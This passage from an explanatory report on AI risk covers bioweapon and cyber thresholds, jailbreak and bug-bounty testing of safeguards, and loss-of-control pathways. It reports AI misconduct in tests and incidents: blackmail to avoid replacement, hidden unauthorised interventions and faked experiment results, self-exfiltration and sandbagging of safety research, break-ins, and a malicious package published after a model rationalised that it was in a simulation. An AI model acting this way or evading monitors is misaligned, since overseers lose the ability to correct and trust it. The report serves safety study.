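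Anthropic's position on CB-2 is harder to interpret because the threshold changed in May. Before then, it covered AI that could "significantly help" the attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now depends on whether AI could replace scarce specialists. In August, Anthropic said that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. This suggests that they might have met the old one.

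One argument for the new wording is that significant help raises an existing team's chance of success, while a model that replaces scarce specialists could also raise the number of teams able to try. In the formula above, the two increases multiply. But the older wording also covered a real danger, and thezvi worries about a threshold that considers only the replacement of experts. He accepts that developers may sometimes loosen a rule on good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar for this, especially when a decision about a model is pending.

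OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar middle position for Astra, the company's strongest model. On four proxy tests of dangerous biological design ability, Astra scored below the thresholds that OpenAI treats as signs of its Critical level. OpenAI set most of those thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary.

### A laboratory trial with novices

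Planning exercises and written tests leave out the physical work, which may be the hardest step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that work directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

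Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in research. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

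The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included values below 1, which would mean that AI made success less likely. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

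If that ratio applied to a whole attack, which the trial cannot show, the 100 expected deaths in the first column of the table would become about 140. The range is wide, from 74 to 262, even though this is the largest trial of its kind.

The planners had expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, far more than actually did. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. Its failure to find a difference on the main outcome is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for these models, tasks and users.

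The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial tested mid-2025 models, so it is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles, and novices may have become better at questioning the models. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a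 laboratory, which real attackers would have to do.

Higher scores on written tests also don't show whether newer models give novices more help in the laboratory. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra answered 57.8% of the questions on a virology test correctly. That was the highest score SecureBio had seen, and human experts average 22.1%. But models already beat the experts on this test in 2025, when novices in the laboratory trial gained little from AI help. Someone would have to repeat that trial with the newer models to find out whether they help more, and could use the 2025 results as a baseline.

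### Cyberattack and OpenAI's Critical level

Cyber ability is easier to test because the model can attempt the harmful task itself on a practice target, without a novice having to carry out its instructions.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In either case, a group with ordinary computer skills could attempt attacks that once required a specialist team.

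According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had a few days of test results and expert assessments when it said on August 7 that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

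Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. But a perfect score can reflect memory as well as skill. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

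Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws and built working attacks in both. These results led to the September 1 designation, the first time OpenAI had rated a model Critical. The company said its safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation.

OpenAI released Astra two days later with restrictions for most users. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing demonstration attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says only a small group of testers would receive the most advanced features at first. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky.

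These limits can also hinder defenders, who need to find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and even some work unrelated to security.

### How developers test their safeguards

A model that could help an attacker is less dangerous if safeguards keep the attacker from getting that help. Developers therefore test their safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it normally refuses. A universal jailbreak works on almost any question in a field, and a highly effective one does not reduce the quality of the model's answers.

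Which jailbreaks matter depends on the threat model. Anthropic expects a novice to need months and dozens of questions to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak that works only once or makes the model's answers worse would then be of limited use, so the company concentrates on highly effective universal jailbreaks. It admits that this assumption may be wrong, since someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. A patient attacker could also save up questions until a jailbreak works.

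Developers get their most direct evidence from expert probing, in which specialists, and now other AI models, try to break the safeguards. In one set of tests, OpenAI took half of the attack prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. In other tests, the attacker can adapt to Astra's replies over a long conversation. When the attacker is allowed ten attacks, for example, Astra passes only if it withholds dangerous help in all ten.

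Repeated attempts make an attacker much more likely to succeed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The same calculation for Sol, with a 41% chance per attempt, gives a figure above 99%. These are not estimates of success in practice, because real users face additional filters and do not usually send prompts this hard.

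Bug bounties bring in outside testers. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions that the filters should block. The size of the reward matters because someone who could sell a jailbreak for more has little reason to report it, and Anthropic watches for such sales.

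Anthropic also hires firms to search public websites and criminal markets for jailbreaks. As of February, the firms had found no universal jailbreak that worked against the company's newer biology filters. Anthropic acknowledged that finding none in private forums could mean either that none existed there or that the firms had not reached the places where people trade them.

The last part is repairing jailbreaks once they are found. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of no such day in more than six months, but repairing jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer than it had hoped. A repair time that is acceptable against a biology project that takes months may be far too long against a cyberattack that takes hours.

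Breaking a safeguard proves that it can fail, but an unsuccessful test shows only that those testers did not find a way through with the tools and time they had. If 300 independent attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But attackers choose their methods and learn from failures, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands of others.

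Attackers may also avoid the tested safeguard altogether. Some customers have permission to use Anthropic's models without the biology filters, including a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 such exemptions. An attacker could pose as one of these customers or steal a customer's credentials, but Anthropic judges this unlikely because it vets and monitors the customers. In its February report, Anthropic overlooked another route, through outside contractors, for whom the filters had been off for eleven months. The Next Web reports that in August the company corrected its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Jailbreak tests could not have revealed the gap, because the testers used accounts where the filters were on.

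### Hosted models and released weights

Most of these safeguards assume a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by the developer or a partner and is accessed over the internet. Some developers instead release the model's weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards may differ between hosted models and those with released weights.

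| Safeguard | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Can fail against a jailbreak, but the developer can repair the model for everyone | Users can undo it with further training, sometimes on a few dozen examples |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer can run and update them | Users can leave them out |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can restrict or remove a user | They have no effect on someone who already has a copy |
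| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Adds a layer beneath the other safeguards | Remains at first, but users can put the knowledge back |

A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake by repairing the filter, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. This stops the model from helping attackers further, but they keep any plans they have already saved. A developer that releases weights cannot recall the copies, so it has to judge the danger correctly before release, including the danger from better tools that appear later. A realistic test before release would use a version of the model without refusals, because a determined attacker would make one.

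Released models also change the threat model for hosted ones. If a capable model without safeguards is free to download, an attacker gains less by getting past the safeguards on a hosted one. The hosted model then adds less risk, even though the total risk is higher. Anthropic tries to account for this by separately assessing the risk its models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

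Theft can turn a hosted model into a released one. Anthropic's threat model for known weapons includes an attacker who steals the weights, either for private use or to distribute a version without safeguards. The company thinks most attackers would find the theft very difficult, but it does not extend that claim to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. Some of the secret weapons programmes considered under CB-2 could have state backing. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, but it concedes that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this through further training.

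## How is loss of control written as a scenario?

Unlike a misuse scenario, which starts with a person who wants to do harm, a loss-of-control scenario needs an explanation of why an AI system would do harm when nobody asked it to and why the people responsible could not stop it. It also needs to include how bad the result would be, and published definitions differ widely on this.

### Degrees of lost control

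Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works on the subject and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Apollo calls the mildest degree Deviation. It covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national event. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal belongs here, since the authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data. The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious, but the known damage was well below that of a national emergency.

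Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. No known AI incident has been this severe. Suppose the hospital agent from earlier deleted records in every hospital in a country, and doctors had to work on paper for weeks while engineers rebuilt the networks.

Apollo reserves Strict loss of control for harm that is permanent and as severe as possible, meaning human extinction. If people survived but never regained control over AI, the outcome would be too permanent for the Bounded degree and not severe enough for the Strict one, though Bengio and colleagues' definition would still count it as loss of control. Apollo describes its categories as approximate, but they are useful because "loss of control" in a law or company policy could otherwise refer to anything from a misplaced file to human extinction. Apollo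 warns that confusing the degrees leads people to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones.

Apollo also distinguishes the disaster from the conditions that make it possible, which it calls a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a single trigger could start a Bounded or Strict event because at least one advanced system has enough ability, resources and permissions, or could get them by itself. People could create this state by giving capable systems wide access to important infrastructure, or a system could create it by extending its own access. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A society could remain in this state for years without a disaster, so a lack of past disasters would not show that it was safe.

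### Where developers draw their lines

Apollo's degrees sort events by their outcome, which a developer learns too late to act on. Most developers' levels describe the model instead.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has two such levels, both concerned with whether a model could work out that avoiding oversight would help it reach a goal. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its circumstances well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without added safeguards DeepMind cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. It reaches the higher level when DeepMind cannot rule this out even while monitoring what the model writes, including its reasoning. OpenAI's highest tier is very similar.

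The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that uses yellow and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and more controlled use. A red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory tests for risks including deception, self-replication and unsupervised AI research.

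Meta asks whether a model could bring about a particular threat scenario. When it assessed its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it looked for both the ability to act alone and the harmful tendencies that such a scenario would require.

Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what the model can do. The July 2026 policy applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It must also be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model could therefore meet the threshold when used inside an AI company but not when answering customers' questions for a shop.

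This wording has an advantage over a pure test of ability, because a developer can see how much access it has given a model. Stealth is much harder to see, because a model that evades all monitoring leaves the same monitoring records as a harmless one. DeepMind and OpenAI can estimate whether a model has reached their highest levels only through experiments in which testers already know what the model is hiding.

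### Anthropic's eight pathways

A level marks the point at which a developer should worry, but it doesn't describe what might happen next. In February 2026, Anthropic described what might happen by listing eight pathways to catastrophe. It graded seven of them by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult its hardest action would be.

| Pathway | What would happen | How often | How difficult |
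|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly poor safety research | A model repeatedly does safety work less well than it could | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | A model spoils a few important experiments so that researchers reach the wrong conclusion | Low | High |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | A model leaves flaws in the company's software that a later model could exploit | Low | High |
| Poisoned training data | A model alters the material used to train its successor so that the successor acquires harmful aims | Moderate | Moderate |
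| Leaving the company | A model copies itself to outside computers and runs there without oversight | Low | High |
| Hiding inside the company | A model keeps an unmonitored copy of itself running on the company's own computers | Moderate | High |
| Sabotage at another AI developer | A model undermines research at another company that uses it | Varied | Varied |
| Decision sabotage in a government | A model shapes what officials read in order to influence important decisions | High | Moderate |

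The grades help a developer judge where it might catch the model. A difficult action gives the model many chances to make a visible mistake. Frequent misbehaviour requires an aim that persists across tasks, and tests before release are more likely to find such an aim. Anthropic used this reasoning to argue that the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

None of the graded pathways is both rare and easy. A single simple act with catastrophic results would be the hardest to catch, because the model would need neither a lasting aim nor much skill. Anthropic (2025) had already recognised a version of this problem in a pilot report the previous October, which said its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that required long and reliable concealment but less about harms from one-off actions.

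Six of the eight pathways run through Anthropic. The company expects its models to receive their most powerful tools and permissions there first, and they could also gain access to large amounts of computing power. A model inside an AI developer can also influence the next models. Anthropic thinks governments account for most of the remaining risk, although it expected them to adopt AI more cautiously than it had.

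### Two pathways compared

For either of the pathways below to end in catastrophe, five conditions must all hold.

| Condition | A model leaves the company | Safety research gradually weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Motive or error | Something prompts the model to attempt it, and the copy outside keeps acting against its developer's wishes | The model holds back on safety work across many tasks |
| Ability | The model can carry out a difficult plan and then find the money and computers to keep running | The model can do poor work without doing suspiciously poor work |
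| Access | The model can reach the weights and a connection to the outside | Researchers depend on the model's work and seldom check it closely |
| Failure to notice | Nobody stops the first suspicious actions | Nobody can distinguish the poor work from ordinary mistakes |
| Lasting harm | The developer cannot recall the copy, which then helps cause serious damage | The company still relies on the faulty research when a more dangerous model arrives |

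**A model leaves the company.** Anthropic expected that a model trying to leave would begin with a small number of highly suspicious actions, which is when the company can most easily intervene. In a hypothetical case, the first suspicious action comes one hour before the copying starts, and the copying takes six hours. The company then has seven hours to stop the attempt before a complete copy exists outside. A team that responds within an hour would stop it, but a team that reads its records once a day might not find out until the next morning.

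Anthropic was reassured about Opus 4.6 partly because it thought a model trying to escape would fail visibly much more often than it would succeed. It also thought its monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt, and the company could then strengthen its defences. This reasoning is reasonable for a model that struggles with complex tasks, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as more capable of working around restrictions than any model before it.

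If a copy of a model escapes, the developer may not be able to recover it, but the escape may not cause a catastrophe. The copy would have to buy or steal computing power, and Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 might well shut down because it ran out of money or hit a technical error. Anthropic rated this pathway's potential for catastrophic harm as low compared with most of the others. It also suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

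Even if the copy failed to run itself, criminals might steal the weights from an outside computer with weaker security than Anthropic's, which would turn a loss of control into a misuse problem. The argument that the stakes are limited also depends on which model escapes. thezvi rejects it for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic had kept for internal use by August, because he sees no reason to presume that its escape would be anything but "quite bad".

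**Safety research gradually weakens.** A model might write code with a few more errors than usual, spend too long on an unpromising idea, or give a wrong explanation for a failed experiment. These things also happen in honest work, so no single action needs to look suspicious.

A small rise in a model's rate of serious mistakes is hard to notice. Suppose a model normally makes a serious mistake in 5% of research tasks and begins to make one in 6%. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected number rises from 50 to 60. An honest model would make 60 or more mistakes roughly one time in twelve by chance, so the increase proves little. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number rises from 500 to 600, which would almost never happen by chance. But researchers can detect the increase this way only if they know that the normal rate is 5%. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect such an effect by comparing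 areas of research, because they differ so much in difficulty and tools.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is holding back either. Anthropic thought that a model which regularly and deliberately held back would probably mention it often enough for monitors or staff to catch. The exception is a task in which both the reason to do badly and the way to do it are obvious, because the model could then do poor work without writing anything for monitors to find.

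In February, Anthropic relied most on its finding that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have aims that would make it hold back often. People also still took part in all critical safety research, but Anthropic considered this only a weak protection. It estimated that a model holding back would be unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long. A one-week experiment might therefore take a month, which is a serious delay but not a catastrophic one. Anthropic expected human involvement to provide even less protection as it automated more of the research.

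The delay could cause lasting harm in two ways. A safeguard might not be ready when a more capable model requires it, or researchers might approve a safeguard because of a false result. In either case, the warning signs could have been in the records for months, but people could have acted on them only if they had known which of thousands of ordinary mistakes mattered.

Because both scenarios require all five conditions, planners can easily underestimate how likely they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each condition had a one-in-ten chance of holding and that they were independent. All five would then hold once in 100,000 cases. But a better model is likely to be more capable, to receive more access because it is useful, and to be harder to catch. If these three chances each rose to one in two while the other two stayed the same, all five conditions would hold once in 800 cases.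 The risk would be 125 times higher, even though the model was no more likely to have a harmful aim. Developers should expect several of the conditions to change together.

### From sabotage to misalignment

Anthropic has changed which of these dangers it focuses on. Its first policy, from 2023, set a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompted further tests, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen required stronger safeguards. By May 2025 its threat models for automated AI research were mainly about sabotage inside the company rather than stolen weights.

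Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 was a full risk assessment of that concern. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) checked the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer for misaligned autonomous actions that could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for a requirement that had not yet come into force.

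In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 gave three reasons a model might cause this kind of harm. It might pursue a dangerous aim persistently and strategically, pursue one only in some situations (which Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment), or make an innocent mistake when the stakes were particularly high. The report used "sabotage" for all three, although the word usually implies intent.

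The April update dropped the word from its definition of the threat and changed what the definition covered. Anthropic now counted actions that went against its constitution (the document that describes how its models should behave) or were self-evidently undesirable, whether the model intended the harm or caused it as a side effect. It no longer counted "honest mistakes".

A model no longer needs a hostile aim for its action to count under this threat model, but an error alone isn't enough. For example, an agent that has to finish an experiment by evening might turn off a monitoring tool because the tool slows it down. It isn't trying to weaken oversight, but it knows it should leave the tool alone, so the case counts. If the agent turns off the tool because it misread the tool's name, monitoring is still off, but this is an honest mistake and doesn't count.

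Anthropic probably made the change because of how its models had behaved. Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around an obstacle to its task, and in rare cases earlier versions of it had tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic found no sign that the model was following a dangerous long-term aim, so a threat model limited to hostile aims would not have covered this behaviour.

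By August the threat was called "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Anthropic had defined misalignment more precisely. According to thezvi, the definition counts a piece of a model's processing as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution. The processing does not have to be visible from outside. Honest mistakes and careless code remained outside the threat model.

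This boundary makes it easier to decide what to look for, but it leaves out some ways the same harm could happen. thezvi reports an objection from Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, that a model could produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself, by carelessly setting up other AI agents or training a new model. The July policy is broader than the August threat model because it also includes inadvertent sabotage. A developer that leaves honest mistakes out of its misalignment assessment needs to assess them elsewhere, since they can damage safety research just as badly.

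### Are the scenarios too speculative?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and most of these pathways have never happened in full. Anthropic did not believe that Opus 4.6 had any dangerous, consistent aims. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a company should spend money preparing for a scenario in which a model secretly sabotages research to benefit its successors.

Some of the evidence comes from simulations. In experiments by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models acting as agents in high-stakes situations covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Because the researchers designed these situations, the results do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work. They do show that current models can take some of the steps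 in the pathways without being specifically trained to.

Developers also have reasons that do not depend on current models having bad aims. Anthropic argues that once models are about as capable as its research scientists, companies will routinely let them do important technical work with very little oversight. Harm would then be plausible even if dangerous aims were uncommon. The company also found that it could no longer rely on showing that its models were too weak. When it published the sabotage report in February, Anthropic said it had judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold that would have required one. It prepared the report anyway because ruling out that threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it liked.

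Another criticism is that the scenarios are too narrow. thezvi finds many of the eight pathways "cartoonish" in the villainy they require, compared with what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where he argues most of the harm was incidental. Models pursuing their tasks also corrupted part of the training process, which can undermine safety as much as an attack on safety research.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody understands the full range of these risks well. It claims only that its eight pathways, together with others that have similar causes and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the risk. thezvi doubts that a list can support this claim when its creators already have an answer for every item on it. A better test would be to see how well the safeguards handle a scenario their designers had not considered. The incidents at OpenAI came close to such a test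 for the whole industry, and they count against relying on the list alone.

The incidents also weaken the sceptic's case, but only for some pathways. Agents have now broken into other organisations' systems while trying to complete a task, so the first steps of a scenario that begins this way are no longer speculative. A scenario in which a model secretly carries out a long-term plan to help a future model remains much more speculative. In both cases, whether a contained incident could lead to a catastrophe is still a matter of judgement.

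Apollo Research suggests a way to plan without first determining a model's goals. Developers can ask where they will use the system, which tools it needs, what else those tools would let it do, and whether it could do the job with fewer permissions. If an agent that summarises research papers cannot change the monitoring software, it is less likely to disable monitoring, whether through a hidden goal, a shortcut or a misread instruction.

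## What changes when the adversary may be the developer's own system?

A developer can limit an agent's permissions, as banks and armies already do with their own staff. Security planners call the danger from people with legitimate access the insider threat, and a developer can apply many of their methods to its models. But a deployed model differs from a dishonest employee in ways that affect how much warning the developer gets and how far the developer can trust its own tests.

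### Attacker, insider and model

| | Outside attacker | Human insider | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | None, so the attacker has to break in | Whatever the job requires | Whatever the task requires, which at an AI company may include code, research data and computing power |
| Number | One person or a small team | Usually one, since recruiting a colleague risks exposure | Thousands of copies can run at once |
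| Speed | Human speed, or faster with AI tools | Human speed | Many actions a minute, day and night |
| Shared flaws | Attackers have different skills and habits | Colleagues have different motives and weaknesses | Copies run on the same weights, so they share the same flaws |
| Deterrence | Prosecution, if the police can find the attacker | Loss of job, reputation or freedom | No proven equivalent |
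| Influence on the tests and code that check it | Little before the break-in | Some, within the limits of the job | Potentially a great deal, because models write code, run experiments and grade other models |

A break-in is often the first sign of an attack that defenders notice. When an employee or a model already has permission to change a file, the records show only an ordinary edit, so the first sign that something is wrong may come much later.

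Flaws shared by every copy of a model make harm rarer but larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 employees independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of committing sabotage in some situation. The chance that at least one does is about one in ten, and almost all of that person's colleagues will almost certainly be honest. Now suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of one model, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of having a flaw that leads to sabotage in that situation. The average number of saboteurs is 0.1 in both cases, but the copies would all go wrong together, with no honest copy to report them. For the same reason, having one copy approve another's work protects a company much less than having one employee approve another's.

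Models can also affect the checks on their own behaviour. Anthropic told investors about this risk on October 26 in the registration statement for its planned share offering. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the filing says that models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate, grade or oversee them. AI systems assigned to assess other models have also misbehaved.

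Developers still use models as checkers because there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet during tests and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, human review of the flagged set would take about 380 people a full year. Developers therefore rely heavily on checkers that are similar to the systems under investigation, which employers investigating their staff seldom have to do.

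A developer also has powers over a model that no employer has over an employee. It can put the model through the same situation thousands of times, read much of its reasoning, withdraw permissions from every copy at once and retrain it. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of what it is doing. These powers make a model easier to study than an employee, provided that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment.

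### Harm without hostile aims

Programmes against insider threats often look for a motive, such as debt, a grievance or loyalty to a rival. A model may do harm without a comparable motive. In October Anthropic described a test in which it asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to create and carry out examples of interactions with web pages. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, recounts that the model found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. The instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not expressly mention submitting forms. The message ended up as spam and never reached the investigation.

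The more serious cases, in which test agents broke into real systems, also began with an assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's own example of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

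Earlier versions of Mythos Preview showed similar behaviour on a smaller scale. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a user who asked the model to rewrite some code, which meant deleting files, but forgot to provide a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead. Anthropic was fairly confident that such behaviour did not come from a hidden goal.

A better-behaved model can still pose more risk. Transformer notes that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who takes clients to more dangerous places because of their skill. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but handles ten times as many sensitive tasks, incidents rise fivefold.

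### Tests in simulated companies

Researchers test how a model might act with more access by putting it in an invented situation. Anthropic's best-known study of this kind, from 2025, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as agents with access to company email. In the emails, each model found either a threat to replace it or a conflict with its assigned goal.

In one version of the experiment, Exame reports, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure does not predict how often it would do this in ordinary use. The result shows that a model could engage in misconduct when it faces replacement, a prospect that might deter an employee.

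By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its training, and several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test. The company cautioned that the models might already have had information about the test, and that good results on it did not guarantee safety in other situations.

A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used new simulations to test whether models would sabotage code, help cover up fraud, manipulate ratings or encourage people to leak confidential information. In one research scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11. In one run, it edited files so that an experiment appeared to work even though the intended change had never been applied.

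The researchers warned against using these results to rank models by safety, because they had chosen scenarios likely to expose failures and had run each model only 20 times. With 11 hidden interventions in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs might still do so in about one run in seven.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported how often two OpenAI models carried out attacks that nobody had requested. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

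Astra's rate of completed attacks was more than four times Sol's. Completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much better at cyberattack than Sol, so the difference does not mean that Astra was four times as willing to attack. This rate, which reflects both skill and willingness, is the more useful number for estimating harm, but knowing how often each model tried and failed would help a developer judge whether training has made a model more cautious.

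To estimate how often a model would act this way at work, a developer also needs to know how often similar situations arise. If the conditions of the blackmail test occurred in one real task in a million, a 96% rate would produce about one attempt per million tasks. A developer whose agents complete hundreds of millions of tasks could still see hundreds of attempts.

A model told that it is in a simulation can also affect real systems. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Their actions, which they might have treated as harmless moves in an exercise, affected real organisations. A harmful result in a simulation therefore deserves attention even if the model probably identified the setting as simulated.

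### Why test results weaken as evidence

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to infer real behaviour from any test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. This shows that awareness can grow a great deal during training, but a single run under particular conditions does not show how common it was across OpenAI's models.

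*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports newer figures from the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. In an automated behavioural audit, 43% of the model's transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

To produce these scores, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then rates each transcript. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The 43% therefore measures something different from the 20.6% in OpenAI's run, so the two do not form a single trend. The Claude figures can be compared with one another, and the newest is the highest.

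cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or by how much. The direction matters. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make it look too safe. It may also take more risks because nothing seems real, as Mythos 5 appears to have done when it published the malicious package.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 5% of all other situations. If it recognises 43% of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 3.3%, although the rate in real use is 5%. If a later version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate will fall to 1.4%. The developer would see a large improvement, although the rate in real use would still be 5%.

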